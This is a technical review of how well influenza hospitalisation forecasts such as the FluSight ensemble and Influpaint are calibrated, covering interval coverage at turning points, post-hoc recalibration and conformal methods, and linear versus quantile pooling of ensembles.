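Influpaint's overconfidence doesn't seem to be inherent in the method. When its developers ran the finished model on past data, its 50% intervals covered 51% of outcomes in 2024–25 and its 90% intervals covered 85%. Its total WIS was 19% lower than the ensemble's. This run had advantages that no live entry has, because it used corrected admission counts instead of the first reports, and the developers had compared settings on the same seasons. Still, the result suggests that Influpaint's intervals could be much better calibrated without making its forecasts less accurate.

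### Model types, ensembles and experience

Influpaint's swings from season to season make it hard to say which kind of model forecasts flu best. Hines and colleagues compared statistical, mechanistic, machine learning and hybrid models over ten seasons, from 2014–15 to 2024–25, using a rank-sum test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank above another's. No type was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic or machine learning models in the ILI seasons, but there have been no consistent differences since the switch to hospital admissions.

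One possible reason is that statistical models learn from past seasons, and the admissions data included almost none. But the pandemic coincided with changes in the teams, targets and score, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Model type is also a coarse label, since MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH and the Johns Hopkins model that came last on the natural scale in 2022–23 are both mechanistic.

Ensembles did better overall, and the CDC's own ensemble was among the top performers in every season that Hines and colleagues reviewed. It stood out more for consistency than for exceptional scores. In 2022–23, its relative WIS ranged from 0.63 in its best state to 1.00 in its worst, while those of the individual models ranged from 0.32 to 12.35. About 79% of its forecasts ranked in the better half for their place and week, but three models reached the top quarter more often.

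Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, and the correlation was statistically significant in four of the ten seasons. Teams may improve with practice, since they see each year where their models failed. Teams with poor results may also be more likely to drop out, which would produce the same correlation even if no team improved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the same teams over time to see whether their forecasts improve.

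A better score does not necessarily mean better-calibrated intervals. Influpaint's relative WIS was a third lower (better) in its third season than in its first, but the share of outcomes inside its 50% intervals fell by more than half.

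## When do the intervals fail?

The FluSight ensemble's intervals fail mostly when admissions are rising or falling fast, and then they fail in many states at once. They also miss more often for weeks further ahead, though this effect is smaller.

### One to four weeks ahead

Mathis and colleagues report the coverage of 95% intervals separately for each horizon. These are some of their figures:

| Model and season | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
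|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight ensemble, 2021–22 | 89.3% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| FluSight ensemble, 2022–23 | 85.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, 2021–22 | 71.1% | 65.8% | 59.8% | 56.5% |
| FluSight baseline, 2022–23 | 78.7% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| CMU-TimeSeries, 2022–23 | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |

Like the ensemble, most models had higher coverage at one week than at four (18 of 23 in the first season and 14 of 18 in the second). CMU-TimeSeries was an exception, with intervals that widened about as fast as its errors grew.

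How fast the intervals should widen with the forecast horizon depends on whether errors persist from week to week. If the logarithm of a state's admissions changes each week by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the variances add, so the standard deviation after h weeks is σ√h. The four-week interval should then be twice as wide as the one-week interval on the log scale. But growth in an epidemic tends to persist, so a forecaster who misjudges the growth rate repeats the error every week. The uncertainty then grows in proportion to h, and the four-week interval should be four times as wide.

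The next table shows what happens to a forecaster whose one-week interval is right but who widens by √h when the uncertainty grows in proportion to h, assuming normal errors:

| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative width needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relative width stated | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 95% | 83% | 74% | 67% |

The ensemble's coverage fell much less steeply than this. If its errors were normally distributed, its 2022–23 coverage would mean that its 95% intervals were about 75% as wide as they should have been at a horizon of one week and 62% at four. The intervals therefore widened too slowly, but they were already too narrow at one week, which in those seasons meant the week in progress.

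### The worst weeks

Coverage varied far more from week to week than from horizon to horizon. In 2021–22, the lowest weekly coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals was 75% at the one-week horizon and 62% at the four-week horizon. In 2022–23, the lowest figures were 29% and 15%. Across 52 places, 29% coverage means that 37 outcomes fell outside their intervals, instead of the expected two or three.

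The 29% came from the forecasts dated Monday 21 November 2022, when national admissions were rising steeply towards their December peak. (Mathis and colleagues give that date as the end of the predicted week, but predicted weeks end on Saturdays.) The ensemble's WIS at that horizon was also worst for the week ending 26 November.

The intervals failed in similar ways in later seasons. In 2023–24, coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, in the week of the national peak, according to the CDC. The ensemble's national 50% interval also missed the rise that November and the fall in January, which is a mild failure, since a 50% interval should miss half the time. The failures in 2025–26 were more serious because both the 50% and the 95% national intervals missed the rise in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January 2026, as the CDC acknowledges in its evaluation of that season.

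The intervals miss in many states at once because flu rises and falls in most of the country at about the same time. Lemaitre and Lessler put the average correlation between two states' weekly admissions at 0.83 for 2023–24 and 2024–25. A forecaster who mistimes the national wave will be wrong in dozens of states.

This also means that one bad week doesn't prove the intervals were too narrow. If admissions in all states rose and fell together perfectly, calibrated 95% intervals would contain every state's outcome in 19 weeks out of 20 and none in the other week. The stronger evidence against the ensemble is that its coverage was too low over the whole season, and that its worst week came when admissions had already been rising sharply for more than a month.

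### Why models miss the turns

Forecasting models mostly extend what has just happened, either the recent level or the recent trend. In an invented state, weekly admissions run 80, 120, 180, 270, 300, 240, 160, 100. One model carries forward the latest count, and another assumes that the latest weekly growth rate will continue. These are their forecasts for two weeks ahead:

| Forecast made in | Admissions two weeks later | Level carried forward | Trend continued |
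|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 270 | 120 | 270 |
| Week 3 | 300 | 180 | 405 |
| Week 4 | 240 | 270 | 608 |
| Week 5 | 160 | 300 | 370 |
| Week 6 | 100 | 240 | 154 |

Forecasts that carry the current level forward are too low while admissions rise and too high while they fall. Forecasts that continue the trend work while growth is steady but overshoot badly around the peak, as JHUAPL-DMD did in 2024–25. Mathis and colleagues write that most ensembles predict too few admissions during steep rises and too many during steep falls, especially when the models disagree about when admissions will peak.

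The same errors occur in England. *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models* compares a model that fits smooth curves to each area's admissions with two standard time-series methods, ARIMA and Prophet. The standard methods predicted too few admissions during growth, then too many at the peak and afterwards. The smooth-curve model also predicted too many at the peak but adapted quickly.

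Forecasts don't always overshoot, though. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, Schienle (2026) reports that many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early. For hospitalisations with severe respiratory infections, they predicted the turn in late January instead of mid-February. The forecasts were still well calibrated overall.

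Leading indicators, which are data that tend to change before hospital admissions do, can improve forecasts at some turning points. In *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (2023), models that used only past admissions overshot the peak of an Omicron wave in England. Models that also used leading indicators mostly avoided this, but they rose too slowly during the growth phase.

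Another remedy is to build the expectation of a peak into the model. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) does this for three ordinary time-series methods by adding a parameter estimated from the epidemic so far. The change substantially improved forecasts across six waves of US COVID-19 admissions, but the improvement was noticeable only around the peaks. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the parameter stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so most of the benefit came in the second wave.

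Some changes in an epidemic's direction come without warning. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tested three models just before a sudden jump in transmission, and none predicted it. The median will be wrong in such a week whatever the method, but the interval can still contain the outcome if the forecaster has left enough room for a change of direction. In England's winter of 2024–25, the national forecasts had large uncertainty around the flu peak, and their 90% intervals continued to cover close to 90% of outcomes, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. Those forecasts extended only 14 days ahead, which makes the task easier, and their 50% intervals were often too wide.

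### What a seasonal average hides

Consider a 30-week season with 24 quiet weeks, in which a model's 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes, and six turbulent weeks, in which they cover 50%:

(24 × 99% + 6 × 50%) / 30 = 89.2%

The intervals are too wide for most of the season and much too narrow in the turbulent weeks, but average coverage makes them look only slightly narrow. The average could even be exactly 95% if coverage in the turbulent weeks were 79%.

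The ensemble's results show this kind of mixture. At four weeks ahead in 2022–23, its coverage was at least 90% in 61% of weeks but averaged only 77.9% over the season, so it must have averaged between 43% and 59% in the remaining weeks. The season before, coverage reached 90% in only 39% of weeks, but the season average was higher because coverage in the other weeks averaged at least 73%.

One way to expose the mixture is to calculate coverage over short periods and average the squared distances from the target, as *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) does. The square root of that average is a typical coverage error. With weekly periods, this error is 20 percentage points for the invented season above, but it would be only 5.8 points for a model with steady 89.2% coverage. The paper uses windows of 100 time steps, longer than three flu seasons, so pooling the states within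 each week makes more sense for FluSight.

The property that the invented model lacks is conditional calibration, here meaning calibration within each phase of the epidemic:

P(outcome inside the 95% interval | phase) = 95% for every phase

This is less demanding than the strictest version, which requires the probabilities to be right for every distinct forecast. Still, according to *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible case without assumptions about the data. Coverage is easier to achieve for a short list of groups, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that achieves exact coverage in each group.

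Coverage by epidemic phase is hard to interpret, however, because nobody knows for certain that a week was the peak until later. If an epidemic changes direction without warning in one week out of ten, a forecaster's 95% intervals might contain every outcome in the other nine weeks but only half the outcomes in the week of the change. Overall coverage would be exactly 95%, and the forecaster would have stated the right probabilities given what anyone could know at the time.

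A fairer test would group the weeks by something teams know when they submit, such as how fast admissions grew over the previous two weeks. Forecasters could have corrected low coverage that follows several weeks of rapid growth, whereas low coverage in weeks that an analyst later labels as peaks is partly a result of the labelling.

The ensemble's national forecasts for 2024–25 suggest that its intervals did not adapt enough. In the 84 forecasts that Frutos and colleagues scored, the 50% intervals contained 70% of outcomes and the 95% intervals contained 92%. If the errors were normally distributed and all the intervals were too wide by the same factor, the 95% intervals would have contained more than 99%. Intervals that were too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in turbulent ones would produce the observed pattern, though 84 overlapping forecasts from one season are not much evidence.

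Measured coverage also depends on which weeks are included. Frutos and colleagues found 91% coverage for the states' 95% intervals that season, but they left out the first six weeks of forecasts, which they needed to train other ensembles. Lemaitre and Lessler found that the ensemble's 90% intervals covered only 76% of outcomes in 2024–25, down from 86% the season before. The early weeks, when flu was taking off, may account for much of the difference between the two studies.

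### COVID-19 cases by phase

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases failed in the same way, but more severely. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) used estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, to label each state's weeks as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves). Nearly all teams had their highest coverage at the nadir. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

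These failures led the CDC to stop publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

Lopez and colleagues also classified forecasts by direction, calling a forecast "increasing" if it gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Teams made such forecasts most often at the peak, just as the rise was ending. Many teams would have done better to express uncertainty about the direction. The baseline predicted no change, yet it beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases because its intervals were wider.

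One model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage close to 95% in every phase. It combined three machine learning models with weights that its team chose by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so the model made no forecasts for two of the hardest periods.

Forecasts made by human judgement had the best coverage in FluSight's autumn 2022 wave, but their intervals can fail too. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, people predicted too few cases at first and then overshot the July 2021 peak, as the statistical ensemble did. The 90% intervals of the people who forecast cases directly covered 69% of outcomes, the same share as the ensemble's.

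### Differences between states

A model that does well nationally can do very badly in one state. In 2021–22, individual models' relative WIS in single states ranged from 0.46 to 12.58. The ensemble ranged only from 0.58 to 1.08 and did at least as well as the baseline in 47 of 52 places.

Population size explains part of the variation. In 2023–24, relative WIS was generally better in populous states such as Texas and California than in less populous places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. Lopez and colleagues found a similar pattern in COVID-19 forecasts, with most teams doing better against the baseline in large counties than in small ones.

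Chance matters more when counts are small. If a state's expected count is 900 admissions and patients fall ill independently, a 95% interval could be as narrow as 841 to 959. If the expected count is nine, the interval would need to run from 4 to 15, even if the forecaster understood the epidemic perfectly. The same randomness affects the baseline, so a good model has less room to beat it. A poor relative score in Alaska therefore doesn't show that the intervals there failed, because small counts may have required them to be wide.

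Intervals can also fail for states that depart from the national pattern. Florida's admissions early in the 2023–24 season were exceptionally high compared with its neighbours'. When Lemaitre and Lessler withheld those weeks from Influpaint and had it reconstruct them, its estimates were too low. A model that learns mainly from what states have in common can give such a state an interval of reasonable width that is centred too high or too low.

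## Can miscalibrated forecasts be corrected afterwards?

Miscalibrated forecasts can be corrected afterwards if the forecaster keeps making the same kind of error. If a model's 95% intervals have contained only 80% of outcomes for several seasons, anyone can widen its next intervals without knowing how the model works. Some methods estimate the correction from past seasons, while others adjust the intervals during the season, after each outcome. Both can bring average coverage close to its target, but that doesn't make the intervals reliable when an epidemic changes direction.

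### Reweighting a forecast by its past errors

Rumack and colleagues treat the forecaster as a black box and correct its forecasts in three steps:

1. Collect the PIT values of its past forecasts (the cumulative probabilities they gave to the outcomes).
2. Estimate the distribution of these values. Its density g(p) is 1 everywhere for a calibrated forecaster. If outcomes have landed around the 0.9 quantile twice as often as they should, g(0.9) is 2.
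3. Multiply the density f of each new forecast by g:

f*(y) = g(F(y)) × f(y)

Here F(y) is the cumulative probability under the original forecast, and f* is the corrected density. When g(0.9) = 2, the corrected forecast has twice the original density around the original 0.9 quantile.

In their example, outcomes follow N(0, 1), but a forecaster always issues N(0, 2), which is too wide. The PIT values bunch in the middle, so g is 1.41 at the median but only 0.21 at the 0.975 quantile. If h is the true density, g(F(y)) equals h(y)/f(y), and multiplying by the forecast density f(y) gives h(y). The corrected forecast is therefore exactly N(0, 1). Its 95% interval extends 1.96 on each side instead of 2.77, making it 29% sharper. For an overconfident forecaster, the same procedure widens the intervals.

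### The gain in logarithmic score

The expected gain in logarithmic score has a simple formula. For a single outcome y, the gain is

ln f*(y) − ln f(y) = ln g(F(y))

Since F(y) is the PIT value, and PIT values have density g, the average gain is

expected gain = ∫ g(p) ln g(p) dp = −H(g)

H(g) is the entropy of the PIT distribution, which measures how evenly the PIT values are spread. It is 0 for a flat histogram and negative for any other, so the expected gain is never negative. In the normal example, the gain is 0.097, which raises skill by about 10%, but the CRPS improves by only 3.4%.

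This result assumes that future PIT values will have the same distribution as past ones. If their density turns out to be k instead of g, the expected gain becomes

∫ k(p) ln g(p) dp = −H(k) − ∫ k(p) ln{k(p)/g(p)} dp

The first term is the gain from a perfect correction, and the second subtracts a penalty for using the wrong one. Suppose outcomes in the example become more variable, so that N(0, 2) is the right forecast. The old correction would still shrink it to N(0, 1), which would lower the expected score by 0.153, more than the 0.097 the correction gained when it was right.

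Flu forecasts violate the assumption within a single season. Many models underestimate weekly changes, so their PIT values are too high before the peak and too low after it. When these values are pooled over the season, they cluster near 0 and 1, so the correction widens every forecast. A better correction would move the forecasts up before the peak and down afterwards. Rumack and colleagues therefore correct each week's forecast using only forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same calendar week. This works to the extent that seasons peak at similar times.

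### A test on nine ILI seasons

Rumack and colleagues tested the method on 27 forecasters from the FluSight Network, covering the nine seasons from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Each forecaster predicted seven targets for 11 places in each of 29 weeks per season, which gave about 540,000 forecasts in total. The teams had produced them retrospectively, keeping each forecaster's method the same for every season.

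To correct the forecasts for one season, the researchers estimated g from the other eight, which gave them up to 8 × 7 × 11 = 616 PIT values for each week. They made one estimate by smoothing the observed distribution of PIT values and another by fitting a beta curve, which needs less data and can represent overconfidence, underconfidence or bias, but usually goes to zero or infinity at the ends. The final forecast is a weighted average of the original and both corrected versions, with weights chosen to maximise the logarithmic score on the training seasons. Including the original protects against overfitting.

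For ILI one to four weeks ahead, the correction improved the average logarithmic score of nearly every forecaster. The average gain was about as large as the gain from shortening the forecast horizon by one week. PIT entropy rose to nearly zero for all but two very similar forecasters, which scored worse than a forecast that gave every bin the same probability. Across the forecasters, the gain in score closely matched the increase in entropy, as the formula predicts.

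The FluSight Network's ensemble gained less from correction, roughly the equivalent of two days. Correcting the finished ensemble worked better than correcting its members and then combining them.

Onset, peak week and peak intensity were harder to correct. The average score improved for all three, but only about three-quarters of forecasters benefited. Once the peak has clearly passed, a forecast puts almost all its probability on the correct week. Its PIT value is then about 0.5, because the outcome is placed in the middle of that week's probability. Many values near 0.5 look like underconfidence, so the correction sharpens forecasts from other seasons in which the peak is still uncertain at that date.

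The test was also easier than live forecasting. It left out one season at a time, so it corrected the 2010–11 forecasts using errors from as late as 2018–19, and no forecaster changed its method during those seasons. The amount of data is less of a concern, because the beta correction improved the average score with only two training seasons, and the smoothed version did so with four.

### Why past admissions seasons are a weaker guide

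The record for hospital admissions is shorter. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, counted only two usable past seasons because they excluded the first two as distorted by the pandemic. Two more seasons have ended since. Each season covers 52 places instead of 11, but these add less information than 52 independent places would, since flu rises and falls in most states together.

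A correction can also fail because the model changes between seasons. If Influpaint's errors were normally distributed, making its 90% intervals about one and a half times as wide would have brought their coverage to about 90% in 2023–24. Lemaitre and Lessler then revised the model, and coverage fell in 2024–25. The same widening would have raised it only to about 73% that season.

Correcting the FluSight ensemble using the previous season's results could have made its intervals too wide. Based on the coverage that Frutos and colleagues measured, and again assuming normal errors, widening the 95% intervals enough to correct their coverage in 2022–23 would have produced about 99% coverage in 2023–24.

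FluSight's quantile format also makes some forecasts harder to correct. Reweighting a quantile forecast means relabelling its quantiles. In the example of the forecast that was too wide, the old 0.917 quantile becomes the new 0.975 quantile. But if a forecast's standard deviation is only 70% of the correct value, the correct 0.975 quantile is the one the forecaster would have labelled 0.997. FluSight's quantiles stop at 0.99, so whoever corrects the forecast has to guess the shape of the tail.

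### Widening after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference avoids this problem by changing the interval's width directly, without needing a forecast distribution. Conformal inference builds intervals around a point forecast from the sizes of past errors. Its standard guarantee holds only if the order of the observations doesn't matter, but in an epidemic the order does matter. The adaptive version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops that requirement and adjusts its intervals as outcomes arrive.

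Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, describe several forms of the method. In the simplest to follow, the interval runs from w below the point forecast to w above it, and w changes after every outcome:

new w = w + γ × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the intended share of misses, and γ is the learning rate. For a 90% interval with γ = 30, a miss adds 27 admissions to w and a hit subtracts 3, so nine hits cancel one miss.

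The next table applies this rule to the invented state from the previous section. The point forecast is always the last count, and w starts at 50.

| Week | Forecast | w | 90% interval | Admissions | Result | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 30–130 | 120 | Hit | 47 |
| 3 | 120 | 47 | 73–167 | 180 | Miss | 74 |
| 4 | 180 | 74 | 106–254 | 270 | Miss | 101 |
| 5 | 270 | 101 | 169–371 | 300 | Hit | 98 |
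| 6 | 300 | 98 | 202–398 | 240 | Hit | 95 |
| 7 | 240 | 95 | 145–335 | 160 | Hit | 92 |
| 8 | 160 | 92 | 68–252 | 100 | Hit | 89 |

Both misses come during the steepest growth, and the interval is widest just after it. The extra width then helps during the decline. But w takes another 14 hits to return to 47, so the intervals would stay wide through months of low flu activity.

Adding up the updates over T weeks shows why coverage comes right in the long run:

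share of misses − α = (final w − first w) / (γ × T)

In the table, this is (89 − 50)/(30 × 7) = 0.19, which matches the miss rate of two in seven weeks minus the intended 10%. As long as errors are bounded, w is bounded too, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T increases.

But the guarantee is weak over a single season. If no error exceeds D, the gap between actual and intended coverage is at most (D + γ)/(γ × T). With D = 100, γ = 30 and 30 weeks, this limit is 14 percentage points, so the 90% intervals might cover only 76% of outcomes. Over ten such seasons, the limit falls to 1.4 points. A higher learning rate gives a tighter limit but makes the intervals change more from week to week.

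Intervals can have correct long-run coverage without being useful. Susmann and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval that alternates between zero and infinite width, and so contains half the outcomes.

### Adaptive intervals for FluSight's ILI forecasts

Susmann and colleagues also tried four versions of the method on FluSight forecasts. They took point forecasts of national ILI one week ahead from 19 models, used 2010–11 as a warm-up season, and evaluated the intervals on the six seasons from 2011–12 to 2016–17. They worked with logarithms, which keeps the intervals above zero.

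The four algorithms choose how fast to adapt in different ways:

- AgACI runs copies with different learning rates and combines their upper and lower bounds separately.
- FACI also runs several copies, but combines their width settings.
- SF-OGD scales each step according to the size of earlier steps.
- SAOCP keeps starting new copies with limited lifetimes, so that recent ones can take over when conditions change.

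For 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, every combination of model and algorithm came within 10 percentage points of its target coverage. SF-OGD came closest, with coverage errors near zero for all the models. Average interval widths were similar across the algorithms. SAOCP's intervals were slightly narrower, but their widths changed the most from week to week, while those of AgACI and FACI were steadier.

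SF-OGD may not do as well in a season unlike earlier ones. In a simulation where the standard deviation of the outcomes suddenly rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the intervals from SF-OGD and SAOCP covered too few outcomes, while AgACI and FACI kept their coverage near the target.

Widening intervals to improve coverage can make them less realistic, as happened with one model in the flu test. Its forecasts were too low for much of 2011–12, so the algorithms widened the intervals. Because the intervals were roughly symmetric, their lower ends fell to unrealistically low values, even though the only problem was that flu activity was higher than forecast. Something similar happened as flu rose in 2012–13.

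The study doesn't compare the new intervals with those in the teams' own forecast distributions, so it can't show whether FluSight would have benefited from replacing the teams' intervals.

### Correcting all 23 quantiles

Moving each quantile separately would solve the symmetry problem, because misses on the high side would raise only the upper quantiles. But quantiles that move independently can end up in the wrong order. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) tried this on COVID-19 forecasts in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, and at least two quantiles crossed in 87% of weeks on average. Sorting the quantiles afterwards restores their order but can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

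Their method, MultiQT, keeps a hidden running correction for each quantile. Before publishing a forecast, it averages any neighbouring quantiles that are out of order. If the 0.50 quantile has moved to 104 admissions and the 0.55 quantile to 100, it publishes 102 for both. It then updates the hidden corrections according to whether the outcome fell below the published quantiles, which preserves the long-run guarantee for all 23 levels.

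Ding and colleagues tested MultiQT on 15 teams' weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 50 states. Averaged over the states, calibration improved for every team at all four horizons and ended up close to perfect for most teams. The quantile loss, which is equivalent to the WIS, hardly changed and often improved slightly. A team that tunes its model only to the WIS therefore has little reason to make such a correction.

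The COVID-19 series ran for 68 to 152 weeks, much longer than a flu season, so the corrections had more time to settle.

### What calibration costs in width

Li, Menacho and Rodríguez tested adaptive methods on FluSight's hospital admissions data in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2025). They compared ordinary adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with DtACI (a later version of FACI) and CPID, which adjusts the interval width directly and also responds to the accumulated excess of misses.

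They then added a step to each method, marked with a plus sign below, that adjusts the settings for all horizons jointly, because errors at different horizons tend to occur together. The adjustments stay within limits that preserve long-run coverage.

| Method | Average coverage error, percentage points | Average width, admissions | Regret in worst 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 5.25 | 11,033 | 3,353 |
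| CPID | 2.11 | 13,712 | 5,806 |
| DtACI | 3.52 | 18,312 | 4,778 |
| ACI+ | 5.12 | 9,906 | 3,171 |
| CPID+ | 2.15 | 11,824 | 5,599 |
| DtACI+ | 1.50 | 16,910 | 3,755 |

The first two columns of results are averages over 11 interval levels. Regret is given for 90% intervals. It is the amount by which a method's total loss exceeded that of the best fixed setting over the same weeks, measured in the 15-week period where this difference was largest.

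CPID's coverage error was less than half of ACI's, but its intervals were 24% wider. DtACI+ had the smallest coverage error of all, with intervals 71% wider than those of ACI+. Wider intervals were not always better calibrated, as DtACI had wider intervals than CPID and a larger coverage error. The joint adjustment narrowed the intervals by 8% to 14% with little or no loss of calibration. Methods designed to cover the whole future path at once had average widths of about 29,000 to 37,000.

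Li and colleagues built intervals around point forecasts, so their test also does not show how well these methods would correct the quantiles that FluSight teams submit.

### Long-run coverage at a turning point

The regret column is the most relevant to turning points, and the methods rank differently on regret than on calibration. CPID had much better long-run calibration than ACI, but its regret in the worst 15 weeks was 73% higher. A method can therefore meet its coverage target over several seasons and still set its interval widths badly for half a season.

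The delay is longer for forecasts further ahead. A team learns whether a four-week-ahead interval was wide enough only four weeks later. In the invented state, admissions go from 80 to their peak in that time, so the first correction would arrive when growth was over. Ding and colleagues' coverage guarantee allows for delays, but its limit on the error loosens as the delay grows.

To help when cases change direction, a correction must use information available before the forecast misses. The calendar-week method does this when the season peaks at the usual time. For diseases without a regular season, Rumack and colleagues suggest grouping past forecasts by whether cases were rising or falling, though they warn that this may be difficult in practice. For flu, a correction based on recent growth could widen the forecast intervals before the next miss instead of after it.

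## What does combining models do to interval width and coverage?

Averaging the models' probabilities widens the intervals whenever the models disagree. Averaging their quantiles gives intervals about as wide as a typical model's, and so does taking the median at each quantile, which is how the CDC builds the FluSight ensemble. The extra width from averaging probabilities improves coverage if the models were overconfident, but otherwise tends to make the intervals too wide.

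### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

The linear pool averages probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to an outcome of x or less, and wᵢ is the model's weight, then

F(x) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(x)

The quantile average instead takes each level τ in turn and averages the models' quantiles at that level:

q(τ) = Σ wᵢ × qᵢ(τ)

Suppose one model forecasts N(0, 1), another forecasts N(3, 1), and each has weight ½. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. The means are each 1.5 from the centre, so the pool's variance is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. Every quantile of the second model is 3 above the matching quantile of the first, so averaging the quantiles shifts the first forecast up by 1.5, giving N(1.5, 1), which still has a variance of 1.

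| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 3.25 | 1 |
| 50% interval | 0.0 to 3.0 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 4.6 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that, in general, averaging quantiles gives a distribution with the same mean as averaging probabilities but a lower variance.

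Whether the linear pool or the quantile average is right depends on why the models disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend the linear pool if the forecasts describe different possible futures, and the quantile average if they are noisy estimates of the same distribution. In the example, if one of the two models is right and nobody knows which, the pool is exactly correct, and the quantile average's 95% interval contains only 68% of outcomes. If the truth is instead N(1.5, 1) and the models err in opposite directions, the quantile average is exactly correct, and the pool's 50% interval contains 87% of outcomes.

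### Why calibrated forecasts combine into intervals that are too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is always too spread out, unless the forecasts are identical. The proof uses the PIT values, the cumulative probabilities that the forecasts gave to the outcomes. Since the pool averages the models' cumulative probabilities at every point, it also averages them at the outcome, so the pool's PIT value is the average of the models' PIT values. A calibrated model's PIT values spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. For two such models with equal weights, if their PIT values have correlation ρ,

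variance of the pool's PIT = (1/12) × (1 + ρ)/2

The variance of the pool's PIT values is below 1/12 whenever ρ is below 1. The values therefore cluster towards the middle, as they do when intervals are too wide.

Models that use different information have more information together than separately, so a good combined forecast should be narrower than the individual ones. Suppose the outcome is A + B + noise, with all three drawn independently from N(0, 1). A forecaster who sees only A and issues N(A, 2) is calibrated, and so is one who sees only B and issues N(B, 2).

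| Forecast | Average variance | 50% coverage | 95% coverage | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 2 | 50% | 95% | 0.798 |
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 61% | 98.5% | 0.708 |
| Quantile average | 2 | 56% | 97.6% | 0.695 |
| Forecaster who sees A and B | 1 | 50% | 95% | 0.564 |

Both combinations score better than either forecaster, although their calibration is worse. The quantile average is also too wide here, because its centre is more accurate than either forecaster's but its intervals are no narrower.

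If both forecasters are overconfident and state a variance of 1 instead of 2, their 95% intervals contain only 83% of outcomes. The quantile average's intervals contain 89% because its centre is more accurate. The linear pool's intervals contain about 93% because their extra width makes up for most of the overconfidence.

However, that width comes from disagreement between the models, which is only a rough guide to how uncertain the outcome is. If every model extends the current trend past the peak, they may all miss the outcome while agreeing closely, and the pooled forecast will then be hardly wider than the individual ones.

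### Beta-transformed pools for ILI

One remedy is to narrow the pool after forming it. The beta-transformed linear pool passes the pooled probability through the cumulative distribution function B of a beta distribution:

G(y) = B(Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(y))

A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the forecast doesn't change. If both are 2, then B(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which turns 0.9 into 0.972 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The pool's 0.9 quantile becomes the 0.972 quantile, so the intervals shrink. Unequal parameters can also shift the forecast up or down. This method closely resembles the beta correction for single models in the previous section, except that the weights and the correction are fitted together.

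Gneiting and Ranjan tested the beta transformation in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters who each saw different information. The plain pool had a PIT variance of 0.066, well below the ideal 0.083, while the beta-transformed pool's was 0.084. The transformation also reduced the forecasts' typical standard deviation from 1.94 to 1.57. The plain pool's average logarithmic score was −1.922, better than the best single forecaster's −1.992, and the transformation improved it to −1.886.

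In *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022), Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues applied the method to 27 models from the FluSight Network. They combined the models' forecasts of ILI one to four weeks ahead for the nation and the ten regions, and tested the combined forecasts on the three seasons from 2016–17 to 2018–19. For each test season, they chose the weights and beta parameters that maximised the average logarithmic score over all earlier seasons back to 2010–11, fitting each horizon separately.

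They compared three kinds of combination: the plain pool, the beta-transformed pool, and a mixture of two beta-transformed pools, which has twice as many parameters. Each came in a version with fitted weights and one with equal weights. With fitted weights, the average scores were:

| Combination | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| Mixture of two beta-transformed pools | −3.02 |
| Beta-transformed pool | −3.03 |
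| Plain pool | −3.06 |

The plain pool with equal weights scored worst of the six methods. The 0.04 gap between the first and last rows means the best method typically gave the correct bin about 4% more probability than the weighted plain pool did. The gain is small, but one of the two weighted beta methods scored best at every horizon and in every test season.

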